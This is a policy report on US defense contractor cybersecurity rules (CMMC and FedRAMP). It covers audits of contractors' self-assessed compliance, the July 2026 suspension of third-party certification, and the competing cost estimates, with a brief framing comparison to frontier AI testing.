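# Self-assessment and third-party certification in US defense cybersecurity rules, and what they offer frontier AI testing

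## What the rules protect and who has to follow them

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a US Department of Defense program for checking whether the department's suppliers protect the sensitive information they hold. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services for the whole federal government. Cloud services are software and computing power that a vendor runs on its own machines and an agency uses over a network. Both programs have tiers, and companies generally have to produce more evidence of security when a leak or break-in could do more harm.

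On July 13, 2026, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) suspended CMMC's coming requirement that private assessment firms certify many of its contractors. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, the Pentagon will for now rely on companies' self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. It made the change by memorandum and did not amend the regulation, as NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* explains. All of CMMC's levels therefore remain in the regulation, but program managers may require only the self-assessed ones.

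### Why attackers go after suppliers

Contractors design American weapons, make the parts and write the software, so they hold much of the information about those weapons that foreign governments want. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes state-sponsored attackers who try to get at contractors' files through phishing (messages that trick employees into giving up passwords or opening malicious attachments) and badly configured software.

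Small companies are worth attacking too. A machine shop may hold the drawings for one component of a missile, or its network may give attackers a way into the much larger company it supplies. CSIS points out that the theft of weapons data does the same damage whatever the size of the firm that lost it. This is awkward for policymakers, because small firms are also the least able to afford security and its paperwork.

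The Pentagon designed the top CMMC level to counter "advanced persistent threats." Its regulation, eCFR's *Part 170—Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), defines such a threat as an adversary with great expertise and large resources who tries several routes, including physical access and deception, keeps at it for a long time and adapts as the defenders respond. Basic precautions stop many ordinary intrusions but offer much less protection against this kind of adversary.

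### Two kinds of information

The rules protect two categories of unclassified information. Classified secrets fall under a separate regime, which CMMC leaves alone.

Federal contract information (FCI) is the less sensitive of the two. It is information not intended for publication that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service. An unpublished delivery schedule for a batch of army trucks would be an example. FCI excludes material the government has already put on a public website and simple transactional details, such as those needed to process a payment.

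Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect with special handling. Engineering drawings for a missile part are a typical case. *Subpart 204.73* of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules, lists engineering drawings as an example of technical information. If a drawing has a military or space application and the government restricts its disclosure, it is "controlled technical information", and a contractor who receives or produces it for a Pentagon contract has to safeguard it.

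A company that holds CUI faces 110 security requirements, compared with 15 for a company that holds only FCI. Officials can apply the CUI label broadly, and CSIS warns that excessive labelling brings systems and employees into an assessment unnecessarily.

### How a technical standard becomes a duty

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote the 110 requirements. They come from NIST SP 800-171, its standard for protecting CUI on computer systems outside the government, which covers areas including staff training, system access and risk monitoring. Each required safeguard is called a control.

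Under a two-factor login requirement, an employee who opens a system holding missile drawings must give a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device the employee carries, so a thief cannot get in with a stolen password alone. Assessors break a requirement like this into statements that must be true, and under the eCFR a company has implemented the requirement only when every applicable statement holds. A company that uses two-factor login on most, but not all, of the accounts that need it has therefore not implemented the requirement.

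Defense contractors with CUI have had to follow NIST SP 800-171 since 2017. Their contracts impose this obligation, since NIST publishes the standard but does not enforce it. Pentagon contracting officers insert a clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, into every contract except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf goods. A company that signs promises "adequate security" for covered information on its own systems, and the clause makes SP 800-171 binding for those systems. *Subpart 204.73* defines adequate security as protection commensurate with the probability and consequences of a loss, so the purchasing rules tie effort to risk independently of CMMC's levels.

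The clause originally required contractors to follow whichever version of SP 800-171 was in effect when the Pentagon invited bids, unless the contracting officer authorized another. The Pentagon later issued a deviation, summarized in ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, that holds contractors to Revision 2, which CMMC also uses. Contractors therefore have a fixed list of requirements, but the list is not updated when NIST revises the standard.

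The duty then passes down the supply chain, which lawyers call flow-down. ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* states that the contractor must put the same clause into any subcontract whose work will involve covered defense information or operationally critical support. Suppose the Pentagon hires a large company, the prime contractor, to build a missile. The prime sends controlled drawings to a machine shop that cuts the fins, and the shop sends them on to a firm that applies a heat-resistant coating. The prime must put the clause in its contract with the shop, and the shop must put it in its contract with the coating firm. A wholesaler that sells the prime ordinary bolts from a catalog has no such duty because it never sees the drawings.

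A subcontractor that discovers a cyber incident must report it directly to the Pentagon within 72 hours. It must also give the report's number to the company above it, and each company passes the number up until it reaches the prime contractor.

The older clause requires a company to have the safeguards, and CMMC added a second clause, 252.204-7021, that requires it to hold a current result from an assessment of them. Under *Subpart 204.75* of the purchasing rules, if the contracting officer has named a CMMC level in the invitation to bid, the officer may not award the contract to a company without a current status at that level or higher. The officer checks the status in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a Pentagon database. The July 2026 suspension limited the kinds of assessment that officials may demand but did not change the duty to protect CUI.

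According to *CMMC in Effect* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, CMMC requirements also flow down to subcontractors, but only to those that will process, store or transmit FCI or CUI. Yet CSIS reports that primes increasingly demand Level 2, the level for CUI, from small subcontractors whose present work involves none, in case they handle it later. These subcontractors can end up paying for protection, and proof of it, that the information they hold does not require.

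### Contractors' own systems and cloud services

CMMC applies to a contractor's own unclassified systems. The assessment covers systems that handle FCI or CUI, systems that provide security for those with CUI, and any other systems the contractor has not isolated from those with CUI. A contractor can therefore reduce the number of systems assessed by keeping its controlled drawings on a separate network. CMMC does not cover systems that a contractor runs on the government's behalf, because the law treats those as federal systems.

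FedRAMP assesses a product, a cloud service that many agencies might buy. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that Perplexity, an AI company, had recently become the first to complete the full version of 20x, a faster FedRAMP process, at the class closest to the old "moderate" level. The certification covers the security of Perplexity's cloud service, not what the company's AI models can do.

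Each agency still decides for itself whether to use a FedRAMP-certified service. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, inside government and out, took "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the entire government had accepted the risk. FedRAMP replaced "authorization" with "certification" partly for that reason.

### Who does the checking

There are three parties who can check a company's security.

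In a self-assessment, a company's own staff compare its systems with the list of requirements and enter the result in SPRS. A senior official then makes an affirmation, a formal statement to the government that the company complies and will continue to. Self-assessment is the quickest way to cover a large number of firms, but its weakness is that the people who judge the result work for the company that wants the contract.

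The government, as the customer, can also do the checking itself, and the Pentagon has a team for this, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). Its assessors answer to the buyer and have no contract to win. But their number limits how much they can cover, and the CMMC regulation describes the CMMC program as a viable way to carry out the volume of assessments the Pentagon needs.

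An outside body can also do the assessment. For CMMC this is a C3PAO, a private organization authorized to carry out Level 2 certification assessments. Its assessors read the contractor's policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected safeguards to see whether they are in place. The C3PAO is independent of the contractor's staff, but it is not financially independent because the contractor pays it.

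FedRAMP's outside assessors have traditionally been called third-party assessment organizations, or 3PAOs. FedRAMP now calls them independent assessment services. The new name reflects a change in the law. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, FedRAMP itself is now responsible for assessing cloud services, and it may use outside firms to examine and vouch for a vendor's materials.

### The levels side by side

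CMMC has three levels. FedRAMP long used the labels Low, Moderate and High, which come from the ratings agencies give their own systems based on the harm that would result if information leaked, became corrupted or was unavailable. In 2026 it moved to Classes A to D, and its guide for vendors shows how these match the older labels. The control counts below for Classes B, C and D are for the older Low, Moderate and High baselines and come from FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*.

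| Tier | Meant for | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 1 | FCI | 15 | The company, every year |
| CMMC Level 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or a C3PAO, every three years (C3PAO requirement on hold since July 2026) |
| CMMC Level 3 | CUI in high-priority programs that face sophisticated attackers | The same 110 plus 24 more | DIBCAC (on hold since July 2026) |
| FedRAMP Class A (was Ready) | Pilots, testing, negligible-risk uses | A short set of rules, with 7 security indicators | Usually an auditor working under another scheme |
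| FedRAMP Class B (was Low) | Most low-impact systems | 156 | Outside assessor |
| FedRAMP Class C (was Moderate) | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | 323 | Outside assessor |
| FedRAMP Class D (was High) | Most systems at any impact level | 410 | Outside assessor |

The old labels match the new classes less closely than the table suggests. In a July 2026 post, FedRAMP (2026) wrote that Class C "replaces the FedRAMP Moderate impact level", but its guidance on the classes tells agencies not to treat them as one-for-one replacements for the old levels. A class indicates how much evidence a vendor has committed to supply. FedRAMP says many cloud services with excellent security settle for Class A or B because they do not want to pay to produce more evidence.

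People often describe the two programs as versions of one idea, that more sensitive data calls for a more independent assessor. That is a fair description of CMMC. Its requirements also grow from level to level, but within Level 2 only the assessor changes, because the same 110 requirements apply whether the company assesses itself or a C3PAO does.

FedRAMP, by contrast, has mostly kept an outside assessor at all three levels (Low, Moderate and High) and added controls at the higher ones. The 2026 rules continue this practice. They require applicants for Classes B, C and D to supply an independent assessment no more than three months old, although an assessor can update a somewhat older one by reviewing what has changed (FedRAMP, 2026).

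There are exceptions at the bottom of the scale. For simple, low-risk software, FedRAMP offered a "Tailored" baseline that relaxed the checking without shortening the list of controls. It had 156 controls, as many as the Low baseline, but assessors tested only 66 of them. The vendor attested to the other 90, for which FedRAMP's template asked for neither documentation nor independent assessment. Class A is a milder exception, since a vendor can reuse a recent commercial audit known as SOC 2 Type II.

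The 20x process varies the amount of testing for each item. For every security indicator, FedRAMP recommends at least one automated check at Class B and requires at least two at Class C and at least four at Class D. A regulator who wants stricter verification for higher risks can therefore change who does the checking, add items to the list or test each item more, and each option requires different resources.

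Frontier AI evaluation means testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities or tendencies. Developers do most of this testing themselves, much like a contractor assessing its own network, which is why this report compares the two fields.

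## What audits found when contractors vouched for themselves

From the end of 2017, defense contractors that handled CUI were supposed to have the safeguards in NIST SP 800-171, and the Pentagon relied mainly on their word that they did. They did not have to send in a checklist or a score. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), an interim rule that changed this system, submitting an offer counted as attesting that the company would implement the standard. DFARS clause 252.204-7012 did not provide for the Pentagon to check before awarding the contract.

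Contractors had time to prepare. *Defense Industrial Base Controlled Unclassified Information Protection and Cybersecurity Assessment* (Mason and Salmon, 2020), a DIBCAC briefing, traces the policy back to 2013. NIST published the standard in June 2015, and that December the Pentagon told contractors to comply as soon as possible, and no later than December 31, 2017.

Even after the deadline, a company could sign with some of the 110 requirements unmet. It could describe its safeguards in a system security plan and list the missing ones in a remediation plan. The clause set no enforceable date for closing the gaps. A contracting officer therefore had no way to tell whether a company that signed had the safeguards or only intended to get them.

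The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reported that many officials thought they had no right to check contractors' compliance. A 2017 Pentagon memorandum had said that the cybersecurity clause did not require the government to monitor contractors. A lawyer for one Navy command believed that a contractor's self-certification was sufficient oversight and that the command had no contractual right to verify it. An Army Corps of Engineers representative was not familiar with the clause. In November 2018, the Pentagon issued guidance that recommended on-site assessments but did not require them.

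### The 2019 audit

The Secretary of Defense asked for the audit in June 2018. Auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with Pentagon contracts worth $1 million or more. Of these, 17 dropped out because their contracts had expired, they had no CUI, or they kept it on government systems. The auditors assessed the other nine and added a tenth from an earlier audit of missile contractors. One of the ten used government equipment, which left nine company networks to inspect.

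All nine contractors had gaps in multifactor login when the auditors arrived. Two fixed the problem during the audit, so the published count is seven. Auditors had told one of those seven about the same weakness in May 2017, and it still had not finished fixing it in November 2018.

The auditors also compared scans of the same network taken months apart to see whether companies repaired known flaws. At one contractor, 432 of the 638 flaws in a July 2018 scan were still there in September. They included 37 rated critical, and one serious Microsoft flaw dated from 2015. An official there said keeping a full list of unrepaired flaws would take too much effort.

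The Pentagon was poorly placed to notice this because its contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved CUI. They therefore could not have drawn up a reliable list of companies to check.

### A score replaces the signature

The interim rule took effect on November 30, 2020. It required any company that had to follow SP 800-171 to have an assessment no more than three years old in SPRS before it could win a contract. Companies could do a "Basic" assessment themselves, while government assessors carried out the "Medium" and "High" ones. A company scored 110 if it had every safeguard in place. It lost points for each missing safeguard, and its score could fall below zero. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), companies also had to report the date by which they expected to reach 110.

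Requiring a score was an improvement on accepting a signature. An assessor can test a specific claim such as a score of 60, and the rule required contractors to give the government access to their facilities, systems and staff for a deeper assessment. Prime contractors also had to make sure that the relevant subcontractors had a current assessment. However, the rule set no minimum score, so a company could report large gaps and remain eligible.

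Companies still calculated most scores themselves. The Department of Defense expected to carry out about 200 Medium and 110 High assessments a year, enough to cover less than 1 percent of the roughly 39,000 companies winning contracts with the clause each year. It also estimated that a company would need 30 minutes to calculate a Basic score, assuming it already knew which requirements it had not met. The evidence on how contractors read the standard suggests this assumption was too optimistic.

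### The 2022 review of research contractors

The DoD Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in its *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), which covered ten academic and research contractors. Because of the pandemic, auditors made virtual visits and checked settings by screen sharing. They tested selected safeguards they considered critical and found at least one weakness at every contractor.

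CSIS correctly reports that this review found all ten contractors in violation of NIST standards. That summary makes them sound more alike than they were, since no single weakness on the auditors' list affected more than five of them. The table compares the categories that appear in both audits.

| Weakness | 2019 audit (9 networks) | 2022 review (10 contractors) |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login missing or incomplete | 7 | 4 (includes weak passwords) |
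| Known flaws not repaired in time | 6 | 3 |
| CUI on removable media not protected | 6 | 5 |
| Physical security gaps | 2 | 2 |

The two audits covered different kinds of organization, so the lower numbers in 2022 do not show that contractors had improved. They also do not show whether posting scores works, because the interim rule applied only to new or extended contracts and every contract in the 2022 review predated it. The inspector general wanted contracting officers to assess companies on older contracts too. The Pentagon's pricing and contracting director refused, citing the burden of new rulemaking and renegotiation. The inspector general replied that officers already had the authority.

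### What DIBCAC has published

DIBCAC, the Pentagon's own assessment team, was best placed to measure how far companies misjudge themselves. It began with a pilot in June 2019 and completed 16 assessments that fiscal year, then 53 of a planned 110 by mid-June 2020. A typical visit lasted a week, with three days of interviews, document reviews and tests. According to a briefing by Mason and Salmon, the team was then to compare the company's self-assessment with the final result, but the briefing gives no figures for how much the two differed.

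Officials have instead given compliance rates. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reports that John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, DIBCAC's parent, said only 25 percent of companies assessed over several years complied with SP 800-171. Government Executive (2022) reports that McKeown, a Pentagon official, similarly said most vendors fail the department's assessments.

These rates are bad news for security, but they are weak evidence of whether contractors were honest or knew how secure they were. A contractor that gives itself 80 and then receives 80 from DIBCAC has reported accurately, even though it is not compliant. The 2020 briefing also counted companies as compliant if they had a remediation plan with an expected completion date, along with those that had met every requirement. If Ellis used that looser definition, the share that had met every requirement was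 even lower than 25 percent.

### What contractors thought of their scores in 2026

Two industry surveys came out in the same week of August 2026, a month after the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside certification. Both come from companies with a commercial interest in compliance. CyberSheath sells compliance services, and Kiteworks sells a platform for exchanging sensitive data that it markets as a way to prove compliance.

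*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes the CyberSheath survey of 302 contractors. Their average score in SPRS was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. But only 65 percent were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89 percent in 2025 and 94 percent in 2024. Merrill Research conducted the survey in May, so the July suspension cannot explain the drop in confidence.

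In Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, by contrast, 96 percent of 273 contractors were confident that their score would hold up under scrutiny, although the company argues that their evidence lags well behind their confidence. This result conflicts with CyberSheath's unless many of the Kiteworks respondents were only fairly confident and would have fallen outside CyberSheath's top two categories. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, nevertheless wrote that the two surveys are consistent.

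I̶t is tempting to read the CyberSheath result as an admission that contractors inflate their scores.

Falling confidence could equally mean that contractors have learned more about what the standard requires and now see how rough their earlier estimates were. MeriTalk reported on a study in which contractors had less difficulty than before understanding the requirements, which fits this explanation.

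### Why companies fell short

Some companies misread the standard. Sera-Brynn's *Reality check* (2019) draws on assessments of about 50 organizations by a firm that sells such assessments. On average, the organizations had fully implemented 39 percent of the requirements, and none had implemented all of them. One requirement covers "mobile code", meaning programs that a computer downloads and runs, such as scripts in a web page. Many clients thought it was about mobile devices, and 87 percent had not implemented it. Others used multifactor login only for remote users because they misunderstood the standard's term "local" access. Sera-Brynn also cites a trade association survey in which fewer than 60 percent of respondents had read the cybersecurity clause.

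The Pentagon contributed to the confusion. Mason and Salmon reported, among their most concerning findings, that contracts sometimes lacked the clause and did not define the CUI involved. A company can hardly report accurately on how it protects CUI if its customer has not told it which files are CUI.

Optimistic companies pose a different problem, because they may understand a requirement but decide that their circumstances make it unnecessary. In the 2019 audit, one contractor considered multifactor login unnecessary because its building was secure. A research contractor in the 2022 review had switched off its firewall's logs and alerts because few people used the system and the administrator trusted them. Officials could be optimistic too. One at the Missile Defense Agency believed two contractors were fully compliant because they had written plans to fix their weaknesses.

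Other contractors lacked the skill, money or equipment to meet the requirements. One company had to set up multifactor login by hand on each of 200 workstations. DIBCAC's director, Nick DelRosso, told Federal News Network (2026) that contractors still struggle most with multifactor login and encryption that meets the federal standard, which were also the two most common findings in 2020. Encryption is hard partly because a company may have to replace products that do not support the approved kind. Sera-Brynn found that large companies had implemented nearly 60 percent of the requirements on average, compared with 34 percent for small and mid-sized ones. The Pentagon offers contractors free help, but Government Executive reported that only about 1 percent use it.

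Deliberate falsehood is the hardest cause to establish, and the inspector general's audits measured safeguards rather than intent. The audits do include a case of knowing neglect, in which a system administrator acknowledged that the contract required SP 800-171 but said that multifactor login was a financial hardship for small businesses. The rules allowed remediation plans, so this does not prove that the company lied. Kiteworks points to LOGZONE, a contractor that had given itself a perfect 110 and paid $507,144 in June 2026 to settle a False Claims Act case, though a settlement does not by itself establish deceit. Outright lying about scores is probably not the norm, since the average contractor in the CyberSheath survey reported less than half of the maximum.

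### How far the evidence goes

None of these samples was drawn at random from all contractors with CUI. The inspector general's 2019 sample was nonstatistical and left out companies with less than $1 million in contracts. DIBCAC concentrates on priority programs. Sera-Brynn called its own figures optimistic because its clients had sought help, but companies may seek help because they know they are in trouble. The 25 percent compliance rate is therefore a poor estimate for the whole industry, and it could be too high or too low.

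The multifactor result is harder to dismiss. Two of the nine companies in the 2019 audit had a weakness known from the earlier audit, so it is fairer to exclude them. The other seven all had gaps when the auditors arrived. If half of all contractors had fully met the requirement, a random sample of seven would include no compliant company less than 1 percent of the time (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008). The sample was not random, so this is only a rough guide, but the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for most contractors to have been compliant.

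Auditors and contractors also did not always apply the same test. SP 800-171 sets no minimum password length and no fixed time after which an idle computer must lock. The 2019 auditors compared contractors with the Pentagon's rules for its own systems, which call for passwords of at least 15 characters and a lock after 15 minutes. They acknowledged that these rules did not bind contractors, and the Pentagon's deputy chief information officer objected that the department could not lawfully impose them. Some of the companies faulted over passwords and lockouts may therefore have reported their compliance correctly. The DoD Office of Inspector General still lists two of the audit's recommendations as open, including one on policy for contractor-owned systems.

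The evidence lacks a published company-by-company comparison of contractors' own scores with assessors' scores. The 2019 audit could not make one because contractors had no scores to report, and the 2022 review examined contracts that did not require them. The audits are strong evidence that the Pentagon could learn almost nothing about a company's security from its signature, but weaker evidence that a company will score itself badly wrong when it goes requirement by requirement and expects someone to check.

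## How CMMC moved from universal certification to tiers and then to a pause

In the defense policy act for fiscal year 2020, Congress directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a consistent, comprehensive framework for the defense industry's cybersecurity. The Pentagon had already announced one, CMMC, in 2019, and in 2020 it launched the version now known as CMMC 1.0.

After the audits, the Pentagon no longer intended to rely on contractors' own statements about their security. CMMC 1.0 would have required every contractor and subcontractor to get a certificate from an accredited outside firm. It had five levels, with more safeguards for more sensitive information, but every level required the same independent checking. A company that held nothing more sensitive than a delivery schedule for army trucks would have had to hire an assessor, just as a missile designer would.

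Contractors objected that the program was too complicated and would cost small businesses, subcontractors and newcomers too much, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also links the redesign that followed to concerns about complexity.

In November 2021 the Pentagon suspended its CMMC 1.0 pilots and announced CMMC 2.0, which cut the levels to three. It let companies that handle only federal contract information (FCI), and some that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), assess themselves. The Pentagon expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, according to CSIS. But its final rule estimated that about 76,000 businesses would need an assessment by a third-party assessor (C3PAO), according to the law firm Pillsbury.

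CMMC 2.0 took four more years to get into contracts. The Pentagon proposed the program rule in December 2023 and issued the final version in October 2024, and the companion contract rule took effect on November 10, 2025. Commenting on the proposal, MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the government, called independent, in-person audits a fundamental necessity. Meanwhile, companies kept reporting their own scores under the 2020 interim rule. DefenseScoop reports that the long wait led some to put off preparing.

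### The planned rollout

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC 2.0 in four phases to give contractors time to prepare and the assessment industry time to grow.

| Phase | Planned start | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | C3PAO certification for many contracts involving CUI |
| 3 | November 2027 | DIBCAC assessment at Level 3 |
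| 4 | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered solicitations, contracts and option periods |

The contract rule was looser than this schedule suggests. Ramish and Prince (2026) explain in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that, under the program rule, every contract involving CUI was to include a CMMC clause from Phase 1, but the contract rule let program offices decide for the first three years whether to require a particular level. They read this discretion as a sign that the Pentagon doubted whether the industry could comply. Some program offices instead used it to be stricter and asked for C3PAO certificates before Phase 2 began.

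Many contractors also got certified early. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits C3PAOs, counted about 2,000 contractors that had earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025. The Pentagon had projected about 500 in the first year of Phase 1. But 2,000 is less than 3 percent of the 76,000 businesses that the Pentagon expected would eventually need a Level 2 certificate.

### The suspension of July 13, 2026

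The Pentagon suspended the rollout four months before Phase 2 was due to begin. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, signed the memorandum that ordered the suspension and a review. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, issued another that told purchasing staff how to carry out the suspension. Davies's memorandum also stopped Phases 3 and 4, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

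DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, an attachment to the instructions, sets out what changed:

- In new solicitations, program managers may require only a self-assessment, at Level 1 or Level 2.
- If an active solicitation requires a C3PAO or DIBCAC assessment, officials must amend it as soon as practicable.
- If an existing contract contains such a requirement, the contracting officer must remove it at the next scheduled administrative modification or before the government next exercises an option to extend the contract.
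- Officials may grant no CMMC waivers during the review.

If a contract for missile fins requires a C3PAO certificate and the Pentagon can extend it in March 2027, the contracting officer has to remove the requirement before extending the contract, or sooner if a routine modification comes up. Officials can no longer require outside assessments, so the ban on waivers matters mainly because it stops them from excusing companies from self-assessment.

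On September 3, John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's director of pricing and contracting, turned these instructions into a class deviation, an order that departs from the purchasing rules for a whole category of contracts. MeriTalk describes the deviation as binding on contracting officers.

The security requirements, self-assessments and selected government checks all stayed in force. Ramish and Prince note that CMMC had added outside verification to the older rules and had largely ended the practice of signing contracts while a long list of requirements remained unmet. Only the verification is on hold. A company assessing itself at Level 2 can still postpone only certain safeguards, has 180 days to finish them, and faces liability under the False Claims Act if it overstates its compliance.

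The head of CyberSheath, the compliance firm behind one of the August surveys, said the announcement surprised the industry, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026). Davies told reporters that her office had not yet informed the Cyber AB.

Davies set up a CMMC Reform Task Force, with members from acquisition, research, legal and other offices, and gave it 60 days to review the whole program. The Pentagon also published a request for information, inviting comments by August 14. When reporters asked whether the Pentagon might cancel CMMC, neither Davies nor Duffey ruled it out.

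### The Pentagon's reasons

Davies wrote in the memorandum that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more defense suppliers quickly. She and Duffey presented the suspension as part of the purchasing overhaul that Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered, which put speed first. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the press release announcing the decision, the Department of War blamed CMMC's costs for driving innovative companies out of defense work. It relied on data from the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms.

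Davies also argued that there were too few assessors, roughly 100 for more than 100,000 companies, to certify everyone by the November deadline. Critics dispute the shortage. Not every company needed certification by November, either, since CMMC was not due to reach all covered contracts until Phase 4 in 2028.

Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* lists further reasons that Davies's office shared with the Cyber AB, including undefined CUI, outdated standards and too much focus on compliance. These complaints concern what the Pentagon requires and how it labels information, which self-assessment does not address.

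### Why one estimate is nearly six times the other

The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on an initial Level 2 certification. According to CSIS, about $31,000 of that would go to the C3PAO. The rest would cover the company's own work preparing, documenting, taking part in the assessment and making the affirmation. SBA (2026) put the cost at about $593,800.

| Estimate for a small company at Level 2 | Amount | Source |
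|---|---|---|
| Fee paid to the C3PAO | About $31,000 | Pentagon |
| Whole certification, including the fee | About $102,000 | Pentagon |
| Total compliance with self-assessment | About $388,600 | SBA |
| Total compliance with outside assessment | About $593,800 | SBA |

The Pentagon and SBA counted different costs. SBA counted total compliance costs, while the Pentagon assumed that the company already had the necessary safeguards, because contracts had required them since 2017. DoD CIO explains in its FAQ that it does not treat the cost of meeting existing contract requirements as a cost of CMMC. The Pentagon's estimate therefore left out the login tools, encryption, separate networks and security staff that a company with poor security would have to pay for.

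SBA estimates that self-assessment costs a company $388,600. A company that assesses itself pays no C3PAO, so most of that must go on the safeguards and related paperwork. McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026) point out in *Rulemaking by Memo* that companies still have to pay these costs during the pause. The cost of self-assessed compliance would account for up to 79 percent of the $491,800 gap between the two headline estimates.

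By SBA's figures, a company that needs an outside assessor pays $205,200 more than one that does not. That is twice the Pentagon's estimate for the entire certification, which leaves at least $103,000 unexplained. SBA's news release gives no breakdown. Some of the difference may come from mock assessments. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same standard, paid for one before its real assessment. Companies may also spend more on safeguards when they know an outsider will test them, in which case part of the extra money buys security that self-assessment would not have produced.

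The Pentagon's method is better for judging how much certification adds to costs, but a company deciding whether to enter the defense market cares about the total cost. CSIS explains that a newcomer may have to pay for systems, training and an assessment before it can compete for its first contract, while an established supplier may already have a compliant network. Contractors on cost-reimbursement contracts may be able to charge some of the expense to the government. Those on fixed-price contracts have to build it into future bids, and they recover it only if they win.

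The argument is much weaker for companies that have held CUI for years. They agreed to provide these safeguards, and the pause saves them most of SBA's $593,800 only if they continue to operate without the safeguards.

The Pentagon's other cost figure is harder to interpret. Citing SBA's findings, Davies said that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, or more than $70,000 each if spread over 100,000 companies. DefenseScoop's account does not make clear whether that total includes the cost of safeguards the companies were already required to have.

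### What the industry told the Pentagon

The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, lists the seven questions in the Pentagon's request for information. The Pentagon wanted to know which safeguards reduced risk most, which cost a lot for little benefit, and how it could streamline self-assessment.

In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Davies counted more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages, and said more than half of the respondents favored pausing CMMC and seeking some reform. A respondent can want reform and still want outside assessors, so this majority shows less support for abandoning outside assessment than it might seem to. The Cyber AB asked for less duplicate documentation and more consistent interpretation of the standard, but called self-assessment a failed method.

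Federal News Network's October 26 investigation, which Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarizes, drew on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. It is unclear why this total is lower than Davies's. If the summaries are representative, almost half of all responses came from outside the industry, so we cannot infer from her "more than half" what most contractors wanted.

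Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also named the cost of outside assessors. Hive Systems sells CMMC services and has an interest in companies continuing to prepare, but the Pentagon reported similar feedback about the uncertainty. In a LinkedIn post, Davies's office acknowledged that industry and defense leaders saw the government's inconsistent marking of CUI as a primary problem.

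Universities also had difficulties with the rules, and their technology association, EDUCAUSE, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to Pentagon compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

### The case for the pause

Losing small defense suppliers is also a security problem. If the only shop that can machine a certain part stops taking Pentagon work, the Pentagon can't get that part, even if the drawings are safe. SBA says pressure from CMMC caused many firms to leave or consider leaving, but it does not give a number for either group. Subcontractors that had no CUI, but whose primes demanded Level 2 anyway, had to pay to meet requirements that had not applied to them before.

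Going ahead with Phase 2 might also have damaged the program. CSIS suggests that Phase 2 could have required many waivers to keep purchases moving, and reports GAO's warning that relying on waivers would undermine CMMC's core purpose. Routine waivers would encourage companies to wait for one instead of meeting the requirements.

Davies's more basic criticism is that compliance does not equal security. A certificate shows compliance only at one moment, and CMMC concentrates on data. She complained that it never mentioned how to make a manufacturing line resilient to attack. A factory could guard its drawings well and still have to stop production because someone had broken into the computers that run its machines. This is a good argument for changing the requirements, but not for the Pentagon to trust companies' own reports on the existing ones.

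Even the Cyber AB partly agrees with the complaint about paperwork, saying that much of the documentation it produced for its own assessment was out of proportion to the security it gained.

### The case against it

McLaughlin and Rishikof accept that costs fall hardest on small firms but think the Pentagon chose the wrong remedy. They argue that outside assessment is, by the government's own figures, the smaller part of the expense, and that it lets the government confirm that a company spent the rest. They also note that the two memoranda discuss burdens and red tape but never mention China, Russia or the theft of military technology, so in their view the Pentagon counted the full cost of compliance but ignored the cost of stolen designs.

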